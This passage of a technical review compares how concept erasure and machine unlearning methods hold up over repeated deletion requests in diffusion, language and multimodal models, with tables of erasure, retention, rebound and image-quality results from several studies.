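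$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The edited model learns to respond to the target's name as the original model responds to an empty prompt. This is ESD's training objective with $\eta=0$, computed on a fixed set of pictures of the target. The model therefore learns to ignore the name, whereas ordinary ESD pushes its output away from the target.

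Cheng and colleagues then erased six styles in sequence with SalUn and with their own method. The table tracks the first of the six styles and the average of the two retention scores.

| Requests so far | SalUn: first style erased | SalUn: retention | Mutual information: first style erased | Mutual information: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 85.4% | 98% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 79% | 80.3% | 99% | 86.6% |
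| 3 | 78% | 71.4% | 98% | 80.6% |
| 4 | 65% | 65.4% | 99% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 67% | 63.2% | 100% | 70.3% |
| 6 | 64% | 60.2% | 100% | 67.5% |

With SalUn, the first erased style came back in about a third of the images, even though the model was getting worse at drawing styles and objects in general. The mutual-information method showed no such rebound. But its retention fell by 23 points over six requests, almost as much as SalUn's 25, so most of its final lead already existed after the first request. Its near-perfect final erasure scores may partly reflect this general loss of ability.

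### The same targets, sequentially and jointly

Lee and colleagues erased the same targets both one after another and all at once, to separate the effect of repeated editing from that of the number of targets. They used a random sequence of 12 UnlearnCanvas styles and another of 12 objects. In both experiments, they measured retention on the same 12 other styles and remaining 8 objects. They applied two methods, Concept Ablation and Sculpting Memory. Sculpting Memory, a 2025 method for erasing several concepts, updates only a changing selection of the weights and trains each new model to imitate the previous one.

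Each request was tested with one sequential edit and, separately, with a new joint edit of all targets so far. Both strategies started with the same high scores for erasure and for both kinds of retention. In the sequential runs, erasure then stayed high while both kinds of retention fell steeply, for styles and for objects. After 12 sequential edits with Concept Ablation, the model no longer produced meaningful pictures. Sculpting Memory started out much stronger but still collapsed by the twelfth request. The joint edits preserved far more of the concepts that were meant to be kept.

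One flaw in the comparison is that, in the main experiment, joint training stopped as soon as unlearning accuracy reached 99%, while sequential training ran for the fixed number of steps recommended for each method. The sequential models may therefore have been trained longer than necessary. Lee and colleagues later used the 99% rule for both strategies and found that the sequential edits still moved the weights much further. This control concerns weight drift, so it does not show how much retention the sequential runs would have gained from stopping earlier.

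It does show how much training joint erasure takes, however. Six sequential edits took 2,100 training steps in total, as did a single joint edit of all six targets. But a developer who repeats the joint edit whenever a request arrives also has to run the earlier edits of one to five targets, which brings the total to 5,600 steps. The gap between sequential editing and repeated joint editing grows with each further request.

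The collapse also occurred with other kinds of targets and with another model. After erasing only six celebrities, Concept Ablation no longer preserved the concepts it was meant to keep. Lee and colleagues found that ESD also collapsed on a sequence of celebrities in SDXL, a larger and newer version of Stable Diffusion.

### Perfect scores from a ruined model

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also compared joint and sequential erasure in *HyperErase*, and their results show that an erasure score can be badly misleading. Their 14 targets were nudity, ten object classes and three painters (Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso). They erased nudity alone with ESD, then all 14 targets in one joint edit, then all 14 in sequence with nudity either first or last. A nudity detector counted exposed body parts in images generated from 4,703 prompts.

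The third column also covers prompts that attackers designed to bring nudity back. It gives detections as a percentage of the unedited model's, averaged over seven sets of prompts. FID and the CLIP score measure the quality of ordinary images.

| Edit with ESD | Nudity detections | Average over seven prompt sets | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 621 | 100% | 17.8 | 31.1 |
| Nudity alone | 357 | 60.8% | 17.1 | 30.5 |
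| 14 targets jointly | 204 | 38.4% | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| 14 in sequence, nudity first | 0 | 0.0% | 198.9 | 17.3 |
| 14 in sequence, nudity last | 1 | 0.0% | 170.8 | 18.6 |

Erasing nudity first and then editing the model 13 more times left no detected nudity and resisted every attack. However, the resulting FID of 199 and CLIP score of 17 mean that the model can no longer make usable pictures of anything. The single edit did poorly on detections, but it was the only one of the four procedures that left image quality intact.

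The joint edit's result is also misleading, though less so. It left fewer nudity detections than the edit for nudity alone, but its FID rose by almost five points, so some of the drop in detections probably comes from worse images. Still, erasing the 14 targets in one edit did only moderate damage, whereas erasing them in 14 successive edits destroyed the model. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found using different methods and targets.

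The effect also appears with painters. A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 74% of the unedited model's images, in 22% after a single erasure, and in none after the sequence of erasures that began with Van Gogh, at which point the FID was 118. Leonardo can't be used to test the effect, because the classifier's first guess was never Leonardo, even for the unedited model's images.

### Ten mixed concepts

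George, Murata and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. They erased ten objects, people, characters and styles one by one from Stable Diffusion 1.5: Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls, Van Gogh's style, apples, Spider-Man, Lionel Messi, the cartoon style, bananas and Mickey Mouse. They used five random orders and averaged the results. A vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about the generated images.

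They measured retention separately for related concepts, such as Impressionism after erasing Van Gogh, and for unrelated ones. They also computed a CLIP score for the prompts that name a target, to check whether the model still drew the rest of the scene. The unedited model had an accuracy of 89% and a CLIP score of 32.6. Each cell lists the results after one, five and ten requests.

| Method | Erasure (%) | CLIP score, target prompts | Related retention (%) | General retention (%) |
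|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 97 / 83 / 93 | 29.1 / 24.7 / 21.3 | 60 / 30 / 13 | 75 / 35 / 15 |
| ESD-x | 99 / 93 / 96 | 27.3 / 23.0 / 19.0 | 55 / 29 / 9 | 77 / 28 / 8 |
| UCE | 99 / 86 / 96 | 21.2 / 21.5 / 19.5 | 65 / 30 / 8 | 39 / 26 / 5 |
| MACE | 99 / 94 / 97 | 28.2 / 18.5 / 19.4 | 69 / 6 / 3 | 83 / 3 / 2 |
| Concept Ablation | 95 / 89 / 90 | 28.1 / 27.5 / 22.8 | 73 / 58 / 34 | 84 / 64 / 34 |
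| Sculpting Memory | 96 / 64 / 73 | 31.4 / 31.5 / 29.3 | 70 / 72 / 58 | 84 / 78 / 67 |

MACE's general retention was within a point of the table's best after one request but close to zero after five. When other researchers used MACE to erase 100 people in one edit, over 80% of the retained celebrities stayed recognisable. MACE is built to fuse its modules for a list of targets in a single step, so George and colleagues weren't using it as designed when they erased concepts one after another. But anyone using it on a deployed model would have to do the same if requests came one at a time.

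Erasure with ESD-u fell from 97% to 83%, then rose to 93% as general retention dropped from 35% to 15%. The method probably didn't get better at erasing between the fifth and tenth requests. As in the HyperErase control, general damage to the model was probably removing what the individual edits had left behind.

Sculpting Memory, by contrast, kept two thirds of unrelated concepts after ten requests but left targets visible in more than a quarter of the images. George and colleagues report the same tradeoff across the other methods they tried, with stronger erasure accompanied by worse retention. The erasure figure is an average, so we can't tell from it whether Sculpting Memory failed to erase the newer targets or let the older ones return.

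### One hundred requests

Wu and colleagues (October 2026) ran by far the longest sequences of the experiments described here. In separate tests, they removed 100 celebrities, 100 artistic styles and 100 instances (objects and characters) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one concept per edit. The anchors were "person", "art" and "object", respectively. For each test, they measured retention on another 100 concepts of the same kind.

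A vision-language model had to name each pictured celebrity without a list to choose from, which is harder than the usual celebrity test. CLIP classified instances by choosing among the 200 names. Styles have no recognition score, so the table gives the CLIP score between image and prompt. In each pair of numbers, the first is for erased concepts and the second for retained ones. The last column gives CLIP scores on 1,000 ordinary captions after the celebrity, instance and style sequences.

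| Method | Celebrities recognised (%) | Instances recognised (%) | Styles, CLIP score | Ordinary captions, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 / 70.6 | 80.2 / 78.6 | 28.3 / 28.2 | 26.5 |
| ESD | 23.0 / 12.9 | 28.9 / 27.7 | 20.0 / 20.1 | 22.0 / 21.8 / 23.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 2.5 | 20.3 / 20.2 | 24.3 / 19.1 / 23.0 |
| UCE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.2 | 17.3 / 15.8 | 13.2 / 14.2 / 14.0 |
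| RECE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 12.4 | 16.3 / 13.5 / 13.8 |
| SPEED | 0.3 / 54.4 | 5.7 / 66.2 | 14.9 / 15.8 | 22.1 / 22.8 / 13.7 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0 / 0.3 | 2.7 / 2.3 | 21.4 / 21.4 | 25.3 / 22.0 / 25.1 |

SPEED is the only method in the table that removed celebrities and instances while keeping most of those it was meant to retain. The other methods degraded erased and retained concepts about equally badly. ESD left the erased instances slightly more recognisable than the ones it was supposed to keep. Like the other methods, SPEED failed on styles, and its score on ordinary captions dropped by almost half.

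The methods failed in different ways. After the celebrity sequence, Concept Ablation and Sculpting Memory could still follow an ordinary caption fairly well but had lost almost every celebrity. SPEED kept most of the retained celebrities but did worse on ordinary captions, where its images had an FID of 107 relative to the unedited model's, compared with 51 for Concept Ablation. Wu and colleagues point out that SPEED protects only a finite list of concepts at each step, so every edit can disturb prompts that the list doesn't cover. Testing only the retained celebrities would have missed SPEED's worse results on ordinary captions.

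SPEED's results for repeated and joint erasure can be roughly compared. In the two joint tests with 100 celebrities described above, SPEED kept about 95% of the unedited model's recognition rate for retained people. After 100 separate edits, it kept 77% (54.4 compared with 70.6). Repetition may not account for the whole gap, because the face detectors differ and Wu and colleagues ran SPEED without the filter that shortens its retain list.

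These results depend heavily on which model the edits start from. Wu and colleagues repeated the celebrity sequence on two other versions of Stable Diffusion. The pairs are again recognition rates for erased and retained people.

| Method | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 / 70.6 | 88.8 / 70.6 | 88.8 / 75.6 |
| ESD | 23.0 / 12.9 | 79.2 / 58.2 | 62.0 / 41.8 |
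| Concept Ablation | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| UCE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 47.0 / 68.2 |
| RECE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SPEED | 0.3 / 54.4 | 0.6 / 53.2 | 12.2 / 72.0 |

UCE destroyed versions 1.4 and 1.5, but on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder, it preserved most of the retained celebrities and left about half of the erased ones recognisable. ESD behaved very differently on version 1.4 than on version 1.5, even though the two share a text encoder. The figures of 0% after 100 edits for UCE and 12.9% for ESD therefore depend on the model version and shouldn't be treated as properties of the methods. The results for Concept Ablation, RECE and SPEED are much more consistent across versions, and RECE's total failure is the most consistent of all.

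RECE's scores also show a total failure. After the celebrity sequence, its CLIP score on ordinary captions was 16.28 on all three versions of Stable Diffusion. Scores from three different models would be unlikely to match this closely unless each model was producing much the same blank picture for every caption. In a separate run on version 1.4, the calculation failed at request 61 because it reached a matrix that RECE could not invert.

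### What becomes of earlier targets

A high erasure score at the end of a sequence can mean that an earlier target turns into its anchor, as intended, or that it turns into noise. After all 100 celebrity edits, Wu and colleagues prompted the models for Hillary Clinton, one of the erased people. The models edited with UCE and RECE returned black or noisy images, those edited with SPEED and Concept Ablation returned distorted faces, and the one edited with ESD still returned a fully recognisable Clinton. None of the five produced an ordinary portrait of a person, which was the intended result.

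The CLIP scores of George and colleagues support the same conclusion. If a model replaced "apple" with "peach" and drew the rest of the scene, the score for prompts with a target would stay fairly high. After one request, MACE scored 28.2 on these prompts, so most of the scene was still there. After five, its erasure accuracy was nearly the same but its score had fallen to 18.5, which suggests that the targets were missing only because the model no longer drew much of anything.

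Targets can also come back, as the first style did in the SalUn sequence. Three requests after their erasure, the first style had lost 19 points of unlearning accuracy and the second 12, but the third had lost only 3, falling from 90% to 87%. The number of later edits therefore doesn't determine how far a style returns. Some styles may come back more easily than others, or the earliest erasures may be more fragile. One sequence isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

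HyperErase, which works differently from the other methods, comes closest to the results of erasing one concept alone. It is a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. Given a prompt, it generates a LoRA adapter that erases the target in that prompt. If the prompt contains no target, the adapter is meant to have almost no effect. Sun and colleagues trained it on 50 saved ESD adapters for each of the 14 concepts. When trained on all 14 together, it left 359 nudity detections, about as many as ESD left after erasing nudity alone, with an FID of 17.0. Without a correction for the strength of the adapters, 464 detections remained.

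Sun and colleagues then trained the hypernetwork on one concept after another. There were 332 nudity detections when nudity was the last concept trained and 666 when it was the first, compared with 621 for the unedited model. Similarly, the classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 84% of images when the hypernetwork had learned to erase it first and in 22% when it had learned this last. Sun and colleagues attribute the return of erased concepts to catastrophic forgetting, meaning that later training overwrote what the hypernetwork had learned about erasing the first concept. The image generator's own weights had never changed, so without the right adapter it could produce the content again at full quality, with an FID of 17.6.

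On the same 14 concepts, ESD's repeated edits to the generator's own weights ruined the images but kept nudity out, while HyperErase's repeated training of a separate eraser preserved the images but let nudity back in. A tester who recorded only image quality or only nudity detections would prefer one model over the other, but neither would be acceptable to someone who wanted a working generator without nudity.

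### Whether the order of requests matters

The order of erasure could affect how well a particular target stays erased or the condition of the final model. A target's position made a very large difference to its own erasure with HyperErase, but almost none with ESD, because the ESD model had collapsed either way. The FID was worse with nudity first than last (199 and 171) but better with Van Gogh first than last (118 and 156), so these figures suggest no general rule about where to place a target.

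Only one of the experiments directly measures how much the final model varies with order. Wu and colleagues repeated the celebrity sequence in five random orders and found very little variation. The FID on ordinary captions was 46.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. However, they tested only CEASE, their own method for long sequences, which is designed to limit interference between edits, so the result is weak evidence about ESD or UCE. The result is also an average over all 100 targets, which could stay constant even if the model could again generate the first few people erased in every sequence.

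George and colleagues used five orders but reported only the mean, so we can't answer the question from their results either. Averaging does make their comparison of methods fairer, since no method can benefit from one lucky order.

### Newer models and longer sequences

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x. Lee and colleagues also erased a sequence of concepts from SDXL, but only concepts of one kind. Sun and colleagues edited FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, where ESD reduced nudity detections from 710 to 286. Because they erased only nudity, the test doesn't show whether a newer architecture would handle successive erasures any better.

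None of the sequences is longer than 100 edits, and most have 14 or fewer. Wu and colleagues explain that longer tests would be simple in principle, but the tester would have to generate and score thousands of images at every additional step. George and colleagues expect that a deployed model might need hundreds or thousands of removals over its lifetime. Extrapolating from the existing curves would be risky in either direction, since MACE's general retention fell from 83% to 3% within four requests.

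Another open question, according to Lee and colleagues, is how resistance to attacks that recover erased content changes over a sequence of erasures. The HyperErase control includes attack prompts, but a model that can't draw anything has nothing for attackers to recover. A meaningful test would need a model that still works after many edits.

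## Repeated deletion requests in language and multimodal models

In 2024, two teams tested language models on short series of deletion requests, and both found that the models also lost knowledge nobody had asked to remove. Later tests used hundreds of requests and moved from plain text to images of private documents.

### Large requests and repeated requests

In *MUSE*, Lee and colleagues tried removing 3.3 million tokens of text from a model in one edit and in several, to separate the effect of a request's size from the effect of repetition. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, on BBC news articles too recent to have been in its original training data.

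The size test made one edit to the original model and increased the forget set in four steps from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. The repetition test split the 3.3 million tokens into four parts of 0.8 million and removed them in turn, starting each edit from the result of the last. The edited models were then asked about articles they were not meant to forget.

The answers got worse as the forget set grew, with the worst results at 3.3 million tokens, and they also tended to get worse with each further request. Saving up requests for one large edit therefore isn't enough to protect the model, at least with the methods tested: gradient ascent, NPO, and versions of both with a retain term.

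After the first request, plain gradient ascent and plain NPO already scored 0.0 on the retained articles, so later requests could not lower their scores further. The versions that penalise divergence from the original model on the retain set scored 44.8 (gradient ascent) and 45.4 (NPO) on these articles, compared with 55.2 for the original model. But they scored 50.2 and 49.0 on the forget set, far above the retrained model's 33.1. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored 31.0 on the forget set, close to the retrained model, but only 27.3 on the retained articles.

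### Damage to other subjects

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, looked for damage further from the targets. They trained Llama 2 on three collections of multiple-choice questions, then removed parts of one, ScienceQA, in four requests: biology, physics, chemistry and economics. The other two, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, were never targets.

Two of the tested methods, EUL and SOGD, lost accuracy sharply on both CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA after the first request. PO, which trains the model to answer target questions with a random option or a refusal, lost accuracy more slowly, as did a variant called SOPO. Even so, Gao and colleagues put the cumulative loss for PO and SOPO at 20% on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA by the fourth request.

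Those two figures are doubtful, because another table in the same paper shows much smaller losses after the same four requests. In that table, PO scores 75.8% on CommonsenseQA and 77.6% on OpenbookQA, and SOPO scores 76.8% and 77.8%. O3, the method Gao and colleagues propose, scores 78.5% and 80.8%, which they describe as nearly the same as the original model's results. If so, PO and SOPO lost only about two or three points. OpenbookQA also contains science questions, so some loss there could be a proper consequence of removing science.

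Differences in the retained data might explain the conflict, since these methods depend on it heavily. When Gao and colleagues cut the retain set from about 5,000 questions to 250, every method got significantly worse at the science questions it should still have been able to answer. Replacing the missing questions with ones from CommonsenseQA helped little. A developer would therefore need data close to each new target, which may be hard to get for private or rare material.

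The failures were clearer on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Gao and colleagues made three deletion requests, covering 2, 10 and 20 of these authors, and tested the model on questions about real authors. Its accuracy was 89% before any edit. With gradient ascent, accuracy was 86% after the first request and zero after the second. With ordinary training on retained data added, it reached zero one request later, after scores of 86.7% and 65.7%. Because each request was larger than the last, these results combine the effects of request size and number of requests, which *MUSE* had tested separately.

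In a longer run, Gao and colleagues kept the request size constant at two authors. Between the first request and the ninth, PO's accuracy on retained authors fell from 81.5% to 70.8%, and SOPO's from 83.7% to 76.4%. Removal also became less effective over the same requests, with accuracy on held-out questions about the authors to be removed rising from 25.7% to 62.9% for PO and from 31.6% to 60.5% for SOPO. The models may have kept some of their remaining ability only because the later edits removed less.

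### Targets that are already half forgotten

A fair comparison between a first edit and a fifth has to hold the amount of forgetting constant. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with five separate groups of TOFU authors, using NPO with a retain term. It removes the groups one after another from the same model in the continual run, and each from a fresh copy of the original model in the independent runs. It adjusts the training so that each group ends up about equally forgotten in both cases.

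The same amount of forgetting did more damage in the continual run, and the gap widened with later groups. Making the five edits in sequence therefore did more damage than the sum of the losses from making them separately.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues also measured the model's probability of giving the correct answers about each group just before unlearning that group. The probabilities had already dropped considerably, so the model had partly forgotten people whose requests had not yet been processed. The researchers argue that the usual edit strength is then too high, and call the resulting damage cascading degradation.

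The independent runs produce five models, each missing one group, whereas joint erasure would produce one model missing all five. The comparison therefore shows that a removal does more damage when it starts from an edited model, but not how much damage one joint edit would have done.

### How small losses add up

Suppose that each request destroys 3% of whatever ability the model still has. After $n$ requests, the share left is

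$$0.97^n$$

This is about 86% after five requests, 54% after 20 and 5% after 100. A tester who stopped after one request would see a loss too small to worry about. These figures are only arithmetic and assume that the rate stays constant.

The scores that Wuerkaixi and colleagues measured on TOFU can be used to check that assumption for a few requests. They edited a small language model from Microsoft's Phi family and combined several scores on retained material into one measure of utility. The table converts their results into the percentage of remaining utility lost at each request.

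| Method | Request 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Utility left after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, for comparison | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 9.0 | 7.1 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 64.0 | 16% |
| NPO with retain term | 7.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.1 | 40.4 | 35% |
| DPO with retain term | 3.7 | 12.1 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 64% |
| ALKN | 2.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 87% |

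None of these methods loses utility at a constant rate. With NPO, losing 7.9% at every request, as at the first, would have left 66% of the original utility after five requests, but only 35% remained. Extrapolating from the first loss overestimates the remaining utility for the two methods whose losses accelerate.

Assuming a constant loss of 3% per request may be too pessimistic for ALKN, the method that Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose for long series of requests. Its total loss over five requests almost exactly matches that rate, but its last two losses were only about 1% each. The losses of DPO, a preference method like NPO, shrank in the same way. A curve can flatten because the method has stabilised or because its later edits are gentler. Wuerkaixi and colleagues adjusted the learning rates of the older methods as requests accumulated, to prevent a collapse, so DPO's last two figures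 partly reflect that tuning.

The utility score is a harmonic mean, which drops quickly if any one component drops, so a 40% loss on this scale doesn't mean the model has forgotten 40% of what it knew.

### Up to 300 requests

Five requests are too few to show whether a curve is levelling off or about to fall. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues ran up to 300 requests on five language models, the largest with 14 billion weights. They built a new benchmark, PCH, from three kinds of content that a real provider might have to remove: personal information, copyrighted text and harmful material. GPT-4o wrote all of it, so, like TOFU's invented authors, it should overlap little with what the models had already learned.

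Under gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's performance fell rapidly, within 25 requests, on both the forget set and the retain set, so the low forget accuracy is weak evidence that the method can target specific data. Models treated with FIT, the paper's own method, still did well on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge after hundreds of requests, so a long series of requests need not end in collapse.

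Xu and colleagues score forgetting and retention on matching scales. Each score is the geometric mean of three measures: the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and token-by-token accuracy. Matching scales make the trade-off easier to see than in benchmarks that measure forgetting and retention differently. But if any one measure is zero, the whole score is zero, whatever the other two are.

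They also point out a security problem. If enough deletion requests can ruin a model, someone could send many of them to ruin it deliberately.

### Three ways to get a low forget score

A low forget score right after a request can mean that the method has removed the target and little else. The score can also be low before a rebound, or because the model has collapsed generally. It may be the same in all three cases, so a tester needs other measurements to tell them apart.

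| Outcome | Forget score after the request | Forget score after later requests | Retained and unrelated knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective removal | Low | Low | Close to the original | Normal |
| Rebound | Low | Higher | May be close to the original | Usually normal |
| General collapse | Low | Low | Poor | Often poor |

Even a retain score can stay high after a model collapses if its questions are too similar to the ones used in training. Gao and colleagues removed three groups of commands for a digital assistant, about work, travel and the home. After the third request, the model edited with SOGD recognised none of the removed commands and 94.0% of the retained ones. Yet its accuracy on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing had dropped from 88.0% to 2.9%, and on the science questions it produced empty answers or strings of repeated words.

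### A hundred deletion tasks on private documents

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, so they may receive a person's address as text or in a scanned contract. Kawakami and colleagues introduced the PULSE protocol in 2025 to test whether unlearning methods can remove knowledge that a multimodal model acquired in pre-training, and whether the methods remain effective over successive requests. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) thought that long tests on private documents were still lacking and built one with 100 deletion tasks.

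Wang and colleagues invented 1,000 people, gave half of them a medical report and the other half a labour contract, and fine-tuned two multimodal models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, on images of these documents. Each model has seven billion weights. Each task removes seven people, so the full series removes 700. After each batch of ten tasks, they tested each model on 180 people whose information it should have retained.

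A model could answer questions about a visible document by reading it, so some of the test images have the relevant field blacked out. A correct answer about a diagnosis or salary must then come from memory or a guess. Other questions use text alone.

The table gives accuracy on questions with images. The first number in each pair is for people in the forget set, and the second is for people in the retain set. GA-Diff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and KL-Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the model before the edit. MANU suppresses neurons associated with the target. MMUnlearner is another method designed for multimodal models.

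| Model and method | Task 1 | Task 10 | Task 50 | Task 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL**, unedited | 91.2 / 88.9 | 88.1 / 88.9 | 89.0 / 88.6 | 89.1 / 88.1 |
| GA-Diff | 88.2 / 81.8 | 69.3 / 71.6 | 15.2 / 47.8 | 25.3 / 45.5 |
| MANU | 88.2 / 71.5 | 71.9 / 71.5 | 23.9 / 25.5 | 21.8 / 25.2 |
| MMUnlearner | 76.5 / 75.5 | 45.8 / 67.6 | 39.0 / 46.6 | 33.3 / 42.7 |
| **LLaVA-1.5**, unedited | 64.7 / 66.2 | 66.8 / 66.2 | 67.4 / 68.0 | 65.8 / 67.2 |
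| GA-Diff | 61.8 / 56.0 | 49.7 / 46.5 | 38.5 / 42.7 | 34.2 / 41.2 |
| KL-Min | 64.7 / 66.9 | 58.8 / 63.3 | 57.4 / 59.0 | 46.6 / 53.6 |
| MANU | 64.7 / 60.3 | 56.0 / 60.3 | 24.4 / 24.1 | 24.2 / 23.8 |
| MMUnlearner | 50.0 / 52.0 | 38.9 / 48.2 | 35.7 / 54.0 | 32.5 / 57.3 |

Two methods are missing because they failed early. Plain gradient ascent brought LLaVA-1.5 down to 0.0% on the forget set and 17.0% on the retain set by the tenth task. NPO had no valid results on either model from the tenth task on.

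On Qwen2-VL, the first task with GA-Diff or MANU lowered forget accuracy only from 91.2% to 88.2%, and a single task covers so few people that one or two answers could account for the difference. By task 50, GA-Diff's forget accuracy was 15.2%, although the method hadn't changed. The model had also lost almost half of its accuracy on people it should have kept. Like the language model in the experiments by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, it had probably forgotten part of the later targets before their deletion was requested.

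MANU ended with nearly the same accuracy on both groups, around 24%. If the questions offer four options, guessing would score about the same, so the model retained almost no information about anyone in the documents. MMUnlearner on LLaVA-1.5 had the widest gap between the two groups at task 100, and its retain accuracy rose during the series.

These curves fall far more slowly than the 3% example. MMUnlearner's retain accuracy on Qwen2-VL fell from 75.5% after the first task to 42.7% after the hundredth, an average relative loss of about 0.6% per task. A constant 3% loss per task would have left accuracy below 4%. But the average leaves out the first task, which removed 15% of the original accuracy, and it comes only from a method that did not collapse. Guessing also keeps multiple-choice scores above zero as long as the model still picks an option.

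### Measuring rebound, stability and fluency

To find out whether deleted people come back, Wang and colleagues keep a historical forget set, which contains everyone from earlier tasks. With $A^{\text{hist}}_b$ for the accuracy on this set after batch $b$, using the blacked-out images, the rebound is

$$\text{FR}_b=\max\left(0,\;A^{\text{hist}}_b-A^{\text{hist}}_{b-1}\right)$$

They average this over the batches. Only increases count, so a fall in one batch can't cancel a rise in another.

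For MMUnlearner, the average rebound was 1.95 points over the first 50 tasks and 5.45 over all 100, so most of the rebound came in the second half. Its answers were still fluent at that stage, even as information about earlier people returned. Testing only the current task would have missed the rebound.

The historical set grows over time, which complicates the measure. Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of the questions about the first batch of people and 30% of those about the second. Adding the second batch raises the average to 25%, which looks like a rebound of five points even though accuracy on the first batch hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in an additional analysis that follows each batch separately through all later stages. They also track the seven people in the first task. With KL-Min and MMUnlearner, accuracy on questions about these people fell and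 later partly recovered.

The stability measure is the average change in accuracy on the retain set from one batch to the next, in either direction:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=2}^{B}\left|A^{\text{retain}}_b-A^{\text{retain}}_{b-1}\right|$$

A lower score is supposed to be better, but a model that has already lost most of its performance can also score low. MANU's score fell from 11.42 after 50 tasks to 5.12 after 100. The first figure is an average of four changes and the second an average of nine, but both sets of changes add up to about 46 points. Nearly all of the change had therefore happened by task 50, and the model was stable afterwards because it had little performance left to lose.

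The fluency score helps catch such cases. Another language model reads each answer and rates it 0 if it is garbled, 1 if it is understandable but unnatural, and 2 if it sounds normal, without checking whether it is true. MANU's average score for answers about retained people fell from 1.70 after the first batch to 0.17 after the fourth. KL-Min's answers after the first batch averaged 1.99 for retained people but only 0.47 for deleted ones, so an outsider could probably guess from the garbled replies who had asked for deletion.

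Wang and colleagues also tested the models on VQAv2, a set of questions about ordinary pictures. The results can contradict the retain scores. MMUnlearner had the best combination of forgetting and retention on the documents with LLaVA-1.5, but the model's VQAv2 accuracy fell from 69.3% to 53.4% by task 50 and 12.1% by task 100. GA-Diff kept VQAv2 accuracy at 63.6% but did much worse on the retained documents, so both tests are needed to choose between the two methods.

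KL-Min's results are hard to use because the paper's tables disagree. In the document tests, it still works on LLaVA-1.5 after 100 tasks but has no valid result on Qwen2-VL. In the tests on ordinary pictures, it scores 68.5% on Qwen2-VL but has no valid result on LLaVA-1.5 after the first task. One of the tables may have the two models' rows swapped.

All methods processed the tasks in the same order, so the experiment can't show how much the results depend on that order. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, running MMUnlearner once through the 100 tasks in another order would take about 66 hours of training, not counting the tests.

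## Erasure combined with editing, fine-tuning and compression

Besides handling deletion requests, developers correct outdated facts in a deployed model, fine-tune it for new tasks and compress it to run on cheaper hardware. An erasure has to remain effective after these changes, and it shouldn't undo any made earlier.

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) made two changes to the same model in both orders and compared the results. They tested 417 combinations, with Llama-3-8B as the main model.

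| Change | Methods | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Gradient ascent, gradient difference (GD), representation misdirection (RMU) | 3,260 WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity |
| Knowledge editing | Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, MEMIT | Whether the model gives the new answers after a batch of 50 edits |
| Compression | Pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, quantization with GPTQ or AWQ | General knowledge, measured with the MMLU exam |

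GD combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on unrelated text. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations when a prompt concerns the target. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantization stores every weight with fewer bits. WMDP and MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25 on either.

### One pair in both orders

Kolbeinsson and colleagues define two measures. Let $\kappa$ be a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and let $\kappa_{ij}$ be its value when change $i$ comes before change $j$. Then

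$$\text{order-free error}=1-\max(\kappa_{ij},\kappa_{ji}),\qquad \text{order sensitivity}=|\kappa_{ij}-\kappa_{ji}|$$

The first measure shows how well the pair can work in its better order, and the second shows how much the order matters. Lower values are better for both. The paper's formula has a minimum where its explanation and tables use the maximum. Researchers can also average over several settings, such as different levels of compression. Unlearning aims for low WMDP accuracy, so the order-free error is the lower of the two accuracies.

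RMU and 4-bit GPTQ show how the measures work.

| Model | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPTQ only | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| RMU only | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| RMU, then GPTQ | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| GPTQ, then RMU | 0.45 | 0.58 |

On WMDP, the order-free error is 0.27 and the order sensitivity is $0.45-0.27=0.18$. On MMLU, they are 0.42 and 0.05. Unlearning first removed about 94% of the original model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP, while unlearning after compression removed only about a third of the compressed model's above-chance accuracy. A tester who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the order hardly matters and might even prefer to compress first.

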